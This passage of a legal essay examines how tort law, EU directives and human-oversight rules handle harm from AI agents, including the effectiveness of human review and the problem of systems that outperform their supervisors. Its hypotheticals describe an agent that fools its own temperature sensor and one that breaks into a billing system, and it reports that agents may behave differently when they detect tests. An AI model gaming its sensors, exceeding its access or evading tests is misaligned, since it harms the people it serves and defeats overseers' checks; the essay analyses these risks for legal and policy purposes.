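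Ramakrishnan expects courts to be more accommodating because they have often relaxed the proof of causation before. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, judges may presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a judge or jury could conclude that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, the wholesaler could win without reconstructing how a test would have gone. But the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs, and a victim deciding whether to sue cannot count on a judge to apply it.

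Sometimes the victim cannot tell whose system caused the harm. Lior suggests market-share liability, which a California court adopted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). People harmed by the drug DES could not identify who had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Courts have been reluctant to extend this beyond DES, partly because it suits interchangeable products. AI models are less interchangeable than pills, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually log who used it. The idea fits better where people download a model and run it themselves. A victim of a cyberattack may struggle to show that a downloaded model was involved, and Ramakrishnan observes that this gives developers a perverse reason to release models for download, which is riskier.

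The last step limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. The result can depend on whether a court describes the harm as "spoiled stock in a cold store", which was foreseeable, or as "an agent cools its own sensor", which was not. An influential American summary of tort law leaves this choice to "judgment and common sense". Lior wants courts to use the general description, at least for failures in which a system pursues a different goal from the one people gave it. AI companies know that such failures are inherent in the technology, and could otherwise escape liability for all of them.

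Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, are less confident that foreseeability can stretch this far. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier on ten pictures of wolves, all in snow, and ten of huskies, none in snow. The system learned to label any husky in snow a wolf. People would not expect that mistake, but anyone who sells an image classifier knows that it will make some mistakes. Lior's general description therefore seems right for deciding which harms count. It does not help the wholesaler, though, because the developer can accept that spoiled stock was foreseeable and still show that it looked too unlikely to justify spending $40,000.

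### Is the agent a defective product?

Product liability might spare the wholesaler from proving that somebody was careless, but the wholesaler would have to show that the agent was a product and that it was defective. Ramakrishnan calls the first point an open question in American law, and the rulings so far conflict. The federal court in the Garcia case treated a chatbot as a product, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for Lyft's app in 2025. In 2023 a California court held that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them proceed.

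The victim then has to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, like a cracked bottle, so the term poorly describes behaviour that every copy of a model shares. A failure to warn is no easier to prove, since the developer could hardly have warned of something nobody had seen. The victim will probably have to argue that the design was defective.

Courts often compare a design with a safer alternative. The wholesaler could propose a second temperature sensor on the far wall, which would have been cheap and effective. That is an ordinary design claim, like one about a ladder. The claim is more unusual if the only remedy is a different model. Engineers write the instructions that a model works under, and may write them badly, but training automatically produces its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The real complaint may be that the developer tested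 too little, and Ramakrishnan thinks that asking jurors about an "alternative design" is at best a roundabout way of getting them to consider the testing.

Under California's standard jury instruction, once victims show that a design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. But jurors must also consider whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, so what people knew then still matters. Some states use the consumer-expectations test, the strictest form of design liability. The wholesaler might do better under that test, because a cold store that warms up while reporting the right temperature is plainly less safe than its users expect.

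Product liability also generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution. It would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally or one stolen because of poor security, but negligence can cover both.

*Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) describes accidents for which neither the maker nor the operator may be liable. They result from "design limitations", in which a robot behaves badly in a situation its makers did not foresee. A self-driving car may lack the information that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers race on a certain street. Conventional law does not treat leaving out such facts as a design flaw, so if the human operator was also careful, the victim gets no compensation.

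They also recount the history of aircraft autopilots. Airlines, rather than manufacturers, have generally paid for autopilot accidents. Manufacturers at first protected themselves with disclaimers and aggressive litigation. Later they benefited from regulation, because an autopilot that meets federal requirements is unlikely to have a reasonably foreseeable risk of harm. Pilots must also watch the autopilot and override it if necessary, whereas an unattended warehouse has nobody in that role. The makers of an automated system can therefore avoid liability for decades, but this isn't an example of uncompensated victims, since passengers could sue the airline.

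### Too many possible defendants

Several people and businesses may influence an AI system's behaviour before it does harm. In a version of the vaccine case where people were careless, a data supplier sold the developer faulty temperature records and the developer skipped some tests. The warehouse company, as deployer, mounted the sensor beside an air vent, and its manager, as user, told the agent to save even more electricity. An expert believes that exactly one of these acts led to the loss, and puts the chances at 30% for the data, 30% for the testing, 25% for the sensor and 15% for the instruction. Carelessness certainly caused the loss, but the wholesaler's claims over all four acts fail on the ordinary standard of proof, because it can't show that any one act is more likely than not to have been responsible.

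Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several liable parties, but the victim must first establish that they are liable. Lior would do this through *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The AI agent would be the subordinate, and its principals would be whoever could best monitor, supervise and guide it. Early in a technology's life this would usually be the developer, and later it would more often be the operator. If several parties shared control, they would be jointly liable, and the wholesaler would not have to prove whose mistake caused the harm.

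However, an employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and that wrong is often negligence. To find an AI agent negligent, a court would have to decide what a reasonable AI agent would have done. Employers are also not liable for "frolics", in which employees go off on business of their own. Lior believes that AI agents cannot go on frolics, because they exist only to carry out their tasks. But Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a third party in an unrelated conversation. Lior's view is plausible for a robot with one function, but it is hard to accept for a general-purpose model.

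Product liability simplifies the choice of defendant by covering every business that distributes the defective product. Data suppliers and outside testers may not count as distributors, so Ramakrishnan would hold them to a negligence standard, perhaps making them liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. That would protect small contributors from ruinous lawsuits but leave victims with fewer parties to sue, which matters if the developer has a good defence.

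### Rival repairs

The proposed repairs lead to different results even in the simpler version of the vaccine case, where the warehouse company and the wholesaler were careful and the developer could foresee only a 1% risk.

| Rule | What the wholesaler must show | Who bears the $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer was careless and this caused the loss | The wholesaler |
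| Negligence with a malfunction doctrine (Ramakrishnan) | The agent clearly malfunctioned and caused the loss | The developer if the jury infers carelessness, otherwise the wholesaler |
| Strict liability for now (Lior) | The agent caused the loss | The developer |
| Manufacturer residual liability (Guerra and colleagues) | The agent caused the loss, and neither the warehouse nor the wholesaler was careless | The developer |
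| Guarantee scheme (Erdélyi and Erdélyi) | It has a loss that a lawsuit is unlikely to recover | An industry fund, up to its limits |

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but extend it by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. This would help a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress because it would be too broad, and might let people sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to. The narrower duty has some precedent. In 2023 New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial.

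He also proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a case to a jury, which could then find the developer careless without further evidence. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Courts already draw similar inferences from accidents that don't normally happen without negligence. The doctrine would save victims a lot of money on experts. But it relies on a malfunction being good evidence of carelessness, which is more plausible when a chatbot encourages suicide than when an agent does something nobody has seen before. A developer with convincing records of its 1% estimate should still win. The doctrine addresses a problem of proof, so it doesn't resolve the vaccine case, which would be a problem even if everyone knew all the facts.

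Strict liability deals with that case directly. Lior favours it while the risks of AI are poorly understood, and would move to negligence once people know which harms to expect and how to prevent them. In the hypothetical example, a strictly liable developer gains $12,000 on average from knowing which type of agent it has, so it has a reason to run the $5,000 test even if no court would have blamed it for not doing so. If no such test exists, strict liability only changes who pays, because a developer that expects to lose $10,000 still won't spend $40,000 on monitoring.

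Lior also argues that tort law has usually treated new technologies strictly at first and relaxed later. Crootof and Ard's example of industrial machinery doesn't fit that pattern, because courts at first made it harder to sue.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI has benefits that developers cannot charge for. If a developer is strictly liable whenever someone misuses a piece of code, it will make its model refuse many harmless requests for similar code. Supporters of strict liability answer that governments can subsidise useful AI. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing a particular request, and officials would struggle to design a subsidy for each useful capability. Ramakrishnan's argument is strong for misuse but weak for the vaccine case, because nobody benefits from an agent that fools its sensor. Ramakrishnan is open to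 strict product liability for egregious malfunctions.

Guerra and colleagues want to keep the incentives that negligence rules give operators and victims. Under their "manufacturer residual liability", careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer pays when neither is careless. *Liability for robots I* says that this would come close to producing efficient levels of care, robot use, safety research and adoption of safer robots. A related draft, *Liability for Robots* (2021), explains that manufacturers would have to include the cost of accidents in their prices, so unsafe robots would become more expensive and eventually disappear from the market.

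This is probably the best match for the vaccine case, because it gives the developer a reason to look for problems without making the warehouse careless. But courts would still have to examine the operator's conduct in every case. With a general-purpose model, it is also unclear whether "the manufacturer" is the company that trained the model or the one that turned it into a cold-store agent. The draft would leave ordinary malfunctions to product liability and apply the new rule to design limitations, but the sensor trick is hard to classify because the agent carried out its decision exactly as its algorithm specified.

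Erdélyi and Erdélyi oppose strict liability for all AI as too punitive. They propose guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect bank deposits. AI companies in each sector would pay into a fund in advance, with riskier companies paying more. Victims could claim when the harm was unforeseeable or a lawsuit would be too complex. If they accepted an award, they would give up their right to sue. This would be quicker than litigation and would not require stretching the meaning of fault. But compensation schemes that ignore fault can encourage carelessness, often pay only part of a loss, and are expensive to set up. Charging riskier companies more would discourage carelessness, but setting the charges requires estimates of the probability of harm, which nobody has.

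They would also change the Hand formula so that a developer is careless only if P × L > B + U, where U is the social utility of AI innovation. If the agent's social value were $70,000, the developer would not have to monitor it even with a known 10% risk, because the expected harm of $100,000 is less than the $110,000 total of the monitoring cost and the agent's social value. This seems wrong, because monitoring would not deprive anyone of the agent's benefits, and U should include only the benefits that a precaution would sacrifice.

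### What legislators have done

The European Union has gone furthest with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. The new directive expressly counts software, and therefore AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise later from software under their control, including updates.

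Victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. This rule goes further than the weaker version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

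The directive doesn't entirely remove the problem of unpredictable harm. A manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence is harder to satisfy than a negligence standard because it depends on what the whole field knew, rather than what a reasonable developer would have known. It fails if existing science could have revealed the sensor trick, but otherwise the victim may have to bear the loss.

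In any case, our wholesaler could not claim under the directive. Only natural persons can, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured by a spoiled vaccine could sue, but the wholesaler would have to rely on contract or national negligence law.

The European Commission's 2022 draft AI Liability Directive was meant for such negligence claims. Courts would in some circumstances have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it expected no agreement on it, and did so later that year. The presumption would have helped a wholesaler who could prove that the developer skipped its tests, but it would not have helped against a careful developer, because the victim generally still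 had to prove fault.

American legislators have mostly left fault and causation to the courts. A Tennessee statute makes liability for self-driving accidents depend on product liability law, common law or other applicable law. Guerra and colleagues fairly describe this as pushing the problem back. California now bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but a developer can still argue that it took reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability.

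The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work courts often follow, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld. It chose to write "Principles", which recommend what the law should be, rather than a "Restatement", which organises the law that courts have already made. That choice is sensible because courts have decided so few cases on AI liability.

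### When careful developers leave victims unpaid

This failure condition would be met if the reasonable-care standard and the ordinary rules of proof regularly left a class of victims uncompensated, not just one unlucky wholesaler. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care with AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Reasonable care doesn't eliminate the risk of driving either, and negligence law has always left some victims of blameless accidents to bear their own losses.

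AI could leave many more victims with nobody to sue, even while making the world safer. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 1,000 crashes a year, 900 of them through carelessness, so that 100 victims have nobody to sue. Self-driving cars then replace them and cause 300 crashes, of which 30 involve a careless operator or a provable defect. Crashes have fallen by 70%, but the number of victims with nobody to sue has risen from 100 to 270. The case for residual liability or a fund would then be strong.

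None of these scholars shows that this has happened. They rely mainly on hypothetical cases, old technologies and lawsuits without a final judgment. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which people proved that an AI system had injured them, but lost because the developer had been careful or because they could not link the injury to anyone's carelessness. Insurers' records of self-driving crashes are a good place to look, since they would include victims who never sued. Financial and emotional harms come closer to meeting the test, because many victims would have no claim even against a careless developer. But the limits on the duty of care that block these claims are much older than AI, and courts could narrow them without deciding who should pay for unpredictable harm.

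## Systems that outperform the people meant to judge and supervise them

If self-driving cars crashed less often than people, they would change what counts as careless driving. Negligence law compares a defendant with a "reasonable person", an imaginary adult of ordinary prudence. Many AI safeguards also rely on human judgement, by having someone check a system's output and correct its mistakes. Both the legal standard and these safeguards assume that when a careful person disagrees with a machine, the person is usually right.

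In some kinds of medical diagnosis, it is already doubtful that doctors outperform the AI systems they are meant to supervise. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in April, in which an AI model diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did. In one example, a hospital patient with a blood clot in the lungs gets worse, and the medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. The model finds a possible history of lupus in the records and correctly suggests that this explains the symptoms. The real-world part of the study covered only 76 emergency cases, but the model it tested, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024.

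Microsoft reported larger gaps between AI and doctors in October. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors with textbooks and internet searches correctly diagnosed 36%, and doctors without these aids 22%. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

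All of this happened in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients. The doctors were also internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases this hard. So a court can't yet use the results to decide what a careful hospital should do. But Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients, and it would be sensible to decide in advance what the law should be if that study confirms the results.

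### Judging machines by people, and people by machines

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that American tort law favours people over machines. If a crane operator misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by, the victim must prove that the operator was careless. If a computer-operated crane makes the same mistake, Abbott expects the manufacturer to be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it wasn't careless. A building company therefore has a reason to prefer the human operator even when the computer is safer.

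Abbott imagines two vehicles that each travel 10 billion miles, one driven by a person and the other by a computer. The person causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion, so the total is 110 deaths. If engineers make the computer ten times safer, the total falls to 101. If the person instead switches to a computer-driven car without that improvement, it falls to 20. Abbott would therefore accept a weaker incentive to improve the machines if that persuades more people to use them.

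Under this proposal, a developer that proves its system is safer on average than a person would be liable only in negligence. The court would judge whether the system's act was careless by human standards, regardless of how carefully the developer had designed it. Strict liability would return if the evidence changed, for example if a car maker predicted one death per 200 million miles but its cars turned out to cause one per 50 million.

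The bias against machines is probably smaller than Abbott suggests, because strict product liability usually involves comparing the product with a safer alternative design, which already makes it similar to negligence. Abbott's general idea does have some support from economic theory. In *Tort Law for Robots*, Guerra and Pi (2024) model accidents caused by automated technology and find that a tailored negligence standard produces the best incentives for care while people are still adopting the technology.

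An error that no human would make is a good test of the proposal. Suppose radiologists read 10,000 scans and miss 100 tumours. They miss 40 through carelessness, and even a careful radiologist would have missed the other 60. An AI system misses only 30 on the same scans. Ten of these are hard to see, but the other 20 are large tumours that any competent radiologist would have noticed. The system misses them because of a quirk in one brand of scanner.

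Abbott discusses similar cases, including a car that has fewer collisions overall but more collisions with white cars, and diagnostic software that beats doctors in general but not at finding lung cancer. The negligence standard would still apply to the developer in each case, but the developer would probably lose if a careful person would have seen the white car or the cancer. In the scan example, the 20 patients with obvious tumours would have a claim and the other ten would not.

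Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that comparing AI with reasonable people sets too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible because there are too few similar systems. Diamantis would call a system negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same task. For example, if AI reads half the scans and the combined rate is 65 misses per 10,000, a system that misses 30 per 10,000 would not be negligent.

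| Who reads the 10,000 scans | Test of carelessness | Missed tumours | Patients with a good claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Ordinary negligence | 100 | 40 |
| AI system | Would a careful person have missed this tumour? (Abbott) | 30 | 20 |
| AI system | Does the system miss more than the combined rate? (Diamantis) | 30 | 0 |

The combined rate becomes more demanding as good systems spread. Once AI reads 90% of the scans, the rate falls to 37 misses, and a rival system that misses 50 goes from passing to failing. This works well for getting bad systems off the market but poorly for deciding individual cases, because a patient whose doctor would have seen the tumour at a glance gets nothing if the software did well on other people. Abbott's test is better here because the developer can find the flaw by comparing results across scanners, which no patient can do, and it still pays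 for half as many mistakes as the radiologists would have. Neither test helps much with tasks that people cannot do, such as controlling equipment that responds in milliseconds.

Abbott would eventually reverse the comparison and judge people against machines. Courts already refuse to excuse people for being below average. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man of low intelligence to the standard of ordinary prudence. Oliver Wendell Holmes later wrote that the accidents of someone born "hasty and awkward" are as troublesome to the neighbours as those of a careless person. Abbott argues that all of us are hasty and awkward compared with a good enough computer.

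Suppose someone is driving at 40 miles per hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. An ordinary driver might not stop in time, and wouldn't be liable. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, Abbott's "reasonable computer" standard would make the driver liable. People could still drive, but they would pay for nearly all the accidents they caused, and their insurance would become expensive. The standard would not apply if no suitable computer existed, the defendant could not get one, it cost too much, or there was an overriding reason not to automate, such as a law requiring a human operator.

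A court could achieve much of this without a new standard by holding that a reasonable person would have used the machine. Abbott rejects this approach because a machine that is better in general may be worse in the case at hand. If self-driving cars are ten times safer than human drivers overall but only half as safe on ice, a careful driver who skids on black ice would be liable for having driven at all, even though a computer would probably have skidded too.

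This objection is convincing for driving but weaker for medicine, where a doctor can use both the software and her own judgement on the same patient. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court held that the customs of ophthalmology did not excuse a failure to test for glaucoma. A court could treat an AI second opinion in the same way. If it costs $20 and cuts the chance of missing a $300,000 injury by one in 1,000, it prevents $300 of harm on average, so a doctor who skips it is negligent under the Hand formula. The reasonable-person standard can therefore still work when machines outperform people, as long as using the machine is a precaution that a person can take.

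### When a human checks the machine

A doctor who consults AI software still has to decide what to do when she disagrees with it. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act leaves that decision to people. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

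None of this applies yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, so it includes Article 14, which is in section 2.

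Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. Requiring such approval is an obvious way to comply, but it can make decisions worse. Suppose a system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but wrongly overrides 9 of its 90 correct answers. The final decision is then right in 85 cases, compared with 90 without her review.

In general, let a be the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. The final accuracy is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c, so review improves accuracy only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a). For a system with 90% accuracy, c/w must be greater than 9. This reviewer's c/w is 0.4/0.1, or 4, so she lowers the system's accuracy, and she would lower it more if the system were better.

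| Cases the system gets right (of 100) | Cases right after review by the same person |
|---|---|
| 70 | 75 |
| 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 85 |
| 99 | 89.5 |

Warning the reviewer about automation bias may not help either. If a warning made her twice as suspicious, so that she corrected 8 of the system's 10 errors but overrode 18 of its 90 correct answers, only 80 cases would end up right. She needs to get better at telling errors from correct answers, or to review only the cases where the system is least reliable. If the system flagged 15 uncertain cases, 5 of them wrong, and she reviewed only those with her original level of suspicion, she would correct 2 and wrongly override 1, so 91 cases would end up right.

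Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they often aren't. Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose two reviewers as good as the one above both check the same 100 matches, 10 of them false, and make their mistakes independently. On average, only 3.6 of the false matches would pass both checks, but about 17 of the 90 true ones would fail at least one. That may be worthwhile if a false match gets an innocent person questioned or detained. Yet EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage.

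Experiments suggest that these problems are common. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it.

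*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. However, most of the experiments did not test legally required review, and participants often had little training or practice with the system.

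In American bail decisions, judges often see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Giving every reviewer the same power to override therefore wastes the skill of the few who use it well.

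In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Worse, the promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would instead require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

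It is hard to say what evidence should be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for when oversight under Article 14 is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. Airport security tests its screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into baggage scans. A company could similarly mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's work to estimate c and w. An inspector could then check whether the reviewer improves the results, rather than whether the company has appointed one.

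Supporters of human oversight have a good reply, which is that accuracy isn't its only purpose. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports doubts about whether people are good judges of AI decisions. But it also quotes a researcher who recommends learning from the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right to obtain human intervention in some fully automated decisions and to contest the result. A woman who loses a benefit because her records were mixed up with her sister's needs someone who will listen to her and can change the decision. She may also want an official who has to explain the decision and can lose their job over it.

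This reply justifies appeals more than routine approval. In an appeal, the person affected can supply facts that the system lacked, which gives the reviewer an advantage over it. A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a day hears from none of the people affected. She may provide accountability only in the sense that people can blame her for a mistake she had no realistic chance of finding.

### If AI outperforms people at nearly everything

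In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers AI agents that outperform people in general. Kolt expects them to take on three legal roles and illustrates two of these with a start-up whose founder uses agents instead of hiring staff.

AI agents would in practice be subjects of law, whether or not the law treats them as persons. If one agent collects market data from websites, another studies patents for a prototype, and a third prepares financial forecasts for investors, they could break the websites' terms, infringe a patent or mislead the investors without anyone supervising them. They would also be consumers of law, since they might buy data under a contract, negotiate a licence, or have reason to sue a supplier that failed to deliver. An agent currently has no standing to sue, but Kolt points out that agents can already hire humans to act for them on some platforms.

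Finally, agents would make and enforce law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. Agents might later look for tax evasion or issue traffic fines, and eventually decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

Human oversight becomes harder when an AI system helps write the rules for its own supervision. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations so that it can trade online. A milder case already exists. Anthropic's "constitution", which describes how its Claude models should behave, credits several of those models as contributors. Anthropic invited their contributions, and human employees were also among the authors. The agents that draft a statute and those that interpret it may also run on the same model, so they could share its biases and make similar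 mistakes.

Kolt worries that such agents could produce rules too quickly for people to keep up, or reason in ways that people cannot understand. They might also require a standard of care that no human could meet. Abbott's reasonable computer standard would do this by design, but people could comply by letting a machine do the task. That may be acceptable for driving, but it is less acceptable for voting, raising children or running a local newspaper, which people want to do themselves, not only have done well.

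Superhuman enforcement could be harmful even if every rule were clear. Officials currently miss most minor offences, which leaves some room for civil disobedience and for people who break a law to challenge it in court. If AI agents detected and punished every offence, an unjust law would be much harder to resist or reform.

Teaching agents to obey the law would help, but Kolt doubts that it would be enough, because billions of agents could each make lawful decisions that are harmful in combination. Kolt also raises the best counterargument, that corporations and governments already have superhuman abilities and the law has long dealt with them, though with mixed success. The comparison works better for size and power than for supervision, because a corporation consists of people whom investigators can question and prosecutors can charge, and its plans have to be simple enough for those people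 to carry out. Most of Kolt's examples are predictions, so they show where the law relies on human limits rather than where it has failed.

DiMatteo thinks that regulation will be futile if it comes after people have lost the ability to intervene. This is nearly true by definition, but it means that legislators who wait for proof that people have lost control will act too late. To support acting early, DiMatteo cites the Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That principle would support requiring a reliable way to stop an AI system, but DiMatteo then restates it as a much stronger rule against any action with uncertain and potentially dangerous consequences, which could prohibit most new technology.

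McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, makes the opposite case in the same book. Regulators could not tell which lines of research might threaten human existence, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable, so they would obstruct useful work. Regulation in one country could give rogue nations an advantage, and an international agreement would be nearly impossible to verify because governments can hide research. McGinnis would instead subsidise the development of AI that poses no existential threat, which would also teach people more about the possible dangers.

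McGinnis's argument about identifying dangerous research is still strong. A regulator who can't tell which projects are dangerous may stop the ones that would have made AI safer. His claim that the danger isn't imminent has held up less well, since his chapter appeared four months before ChatGPT. *AI Snake Oil* makes a similar argument, objecting to policies based on uncertain estimates of AI risk. An article in Lawfare replies that regulators in other fields have often had to act on risks they could not quantify precisely.

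McGinnis's objections mostly concern bans on research and have much less force against duties that apply when a company starts using a system. An inspector can check whether a hospital is able to switch off its software without predicting which research will end badly. Subsidies for safety research would also improve such inspections, so governments could adopt both the subsidies and the duties.

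### Oversight that doesn't require a better human

The authority to stop a system is the part of Article 14 that remains most useful when the system outperforms its overseer. The manager of the refrigerated warehouse can't run the compressors as efficiently as the agent, but he can see that a room is too warm and switch to manual control. He needs a thermometer that the agent cannot influence, since the agent in the vaccine example fooled its own sensor. He also needs a safe way to stop the agent, because switching off the cooling would ruin the stock, and he needs an employer who won't punish him for a false alarm. Even then, the agent might act too quickly for him to respond. Kolt warns that people may eventually be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, so developers would have to prove that shutdown works before they release a system and for as long as it is in use.

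Logs remain useful too, because people can record what a system did without understanding why. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, though the same delay applies to this requirement. A good log includes the system's inputs and actions, the version of the model, and every human override. It can help a victim prove what caused her injury and help a deployer check whether its reviewers improve the results. People can use another AI system to search logs that are too long to read.

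Independent testing works as long as somebody can eventually find out the right answer. A tester who reads scans badly can still compare a system's diagnoses with later biopsies. Testing becomes less reliable if systems behave differently when they detect a test, as Kolt says current agents often do, or if they break rules in ways people can't easily detect. AI systems could evaluate each other, though a second system may share the first one's faults. Surprise tests and records from ordinary use would also help, because a system has less chance to change its behavior for them.

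The duties most likely to become formalities are routine human approval, general training on automation bias, and any requirement to "correctly interpret" reasoning that nobody can follow. Approval is still worthwhile when the reviewer has information the system lacks, or when one kind of mistake is so much worse than the other that extra caution is justified. Otherwise, regulators should let a deployer replace approval with testing, a working stop procedure and a human appeal for anyone the decision affects. Because a company that wants to save money on reviewers will always be tempted to call them a formality, the deployer should have to show from its own records that the change improves the results.

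## AI agents that break the law without a human wrongdoer

Letting a cold room warm up by accident isn't usually a crime, whether a person or an AI agent does it, but breaking into someone's computer system usually is. Suppose the agent in the refrigerated warehouse instead cuts the electricity bill by entering the power company's billing system without permission and moving the warehouse to a cheaper tariff, which costs the company $30,000. If the manager had done this himself, prosecutors could charge him with computer intrusion and fraud. But he only told the agent to save money, and neither he nor the developer expected it to do this.

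### Why the state of mind matters

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many US states, distinguishes four mental states. A person acts purposely if he wants a result, knowingly if he is practically certain of it, recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if he fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. A driver who kills a pedestrian may be guilty of murder, a lesser offence or no crime, depending on which applies.

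In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected spent bomb casings from an air force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the air force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider that belief. The requirement of a guilty mind protects people from punishment for honest mistakes. Punishing such mistakes would also deter little, since nobody can decide against a crime they don't know they are committing. Legislatures make exceptions to the requirement, mostly for regulatory offences with light penalties, such as selling adulterated food.

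If an agent commits the act and no person had the required state of mind, nobody has committed the offence. A court can't convict the agent, because an AI system isn't a legal person. Whether the agent in some sense meant to enter the billing system therefore doesn't affect the criminal case.

### Routes back to a person

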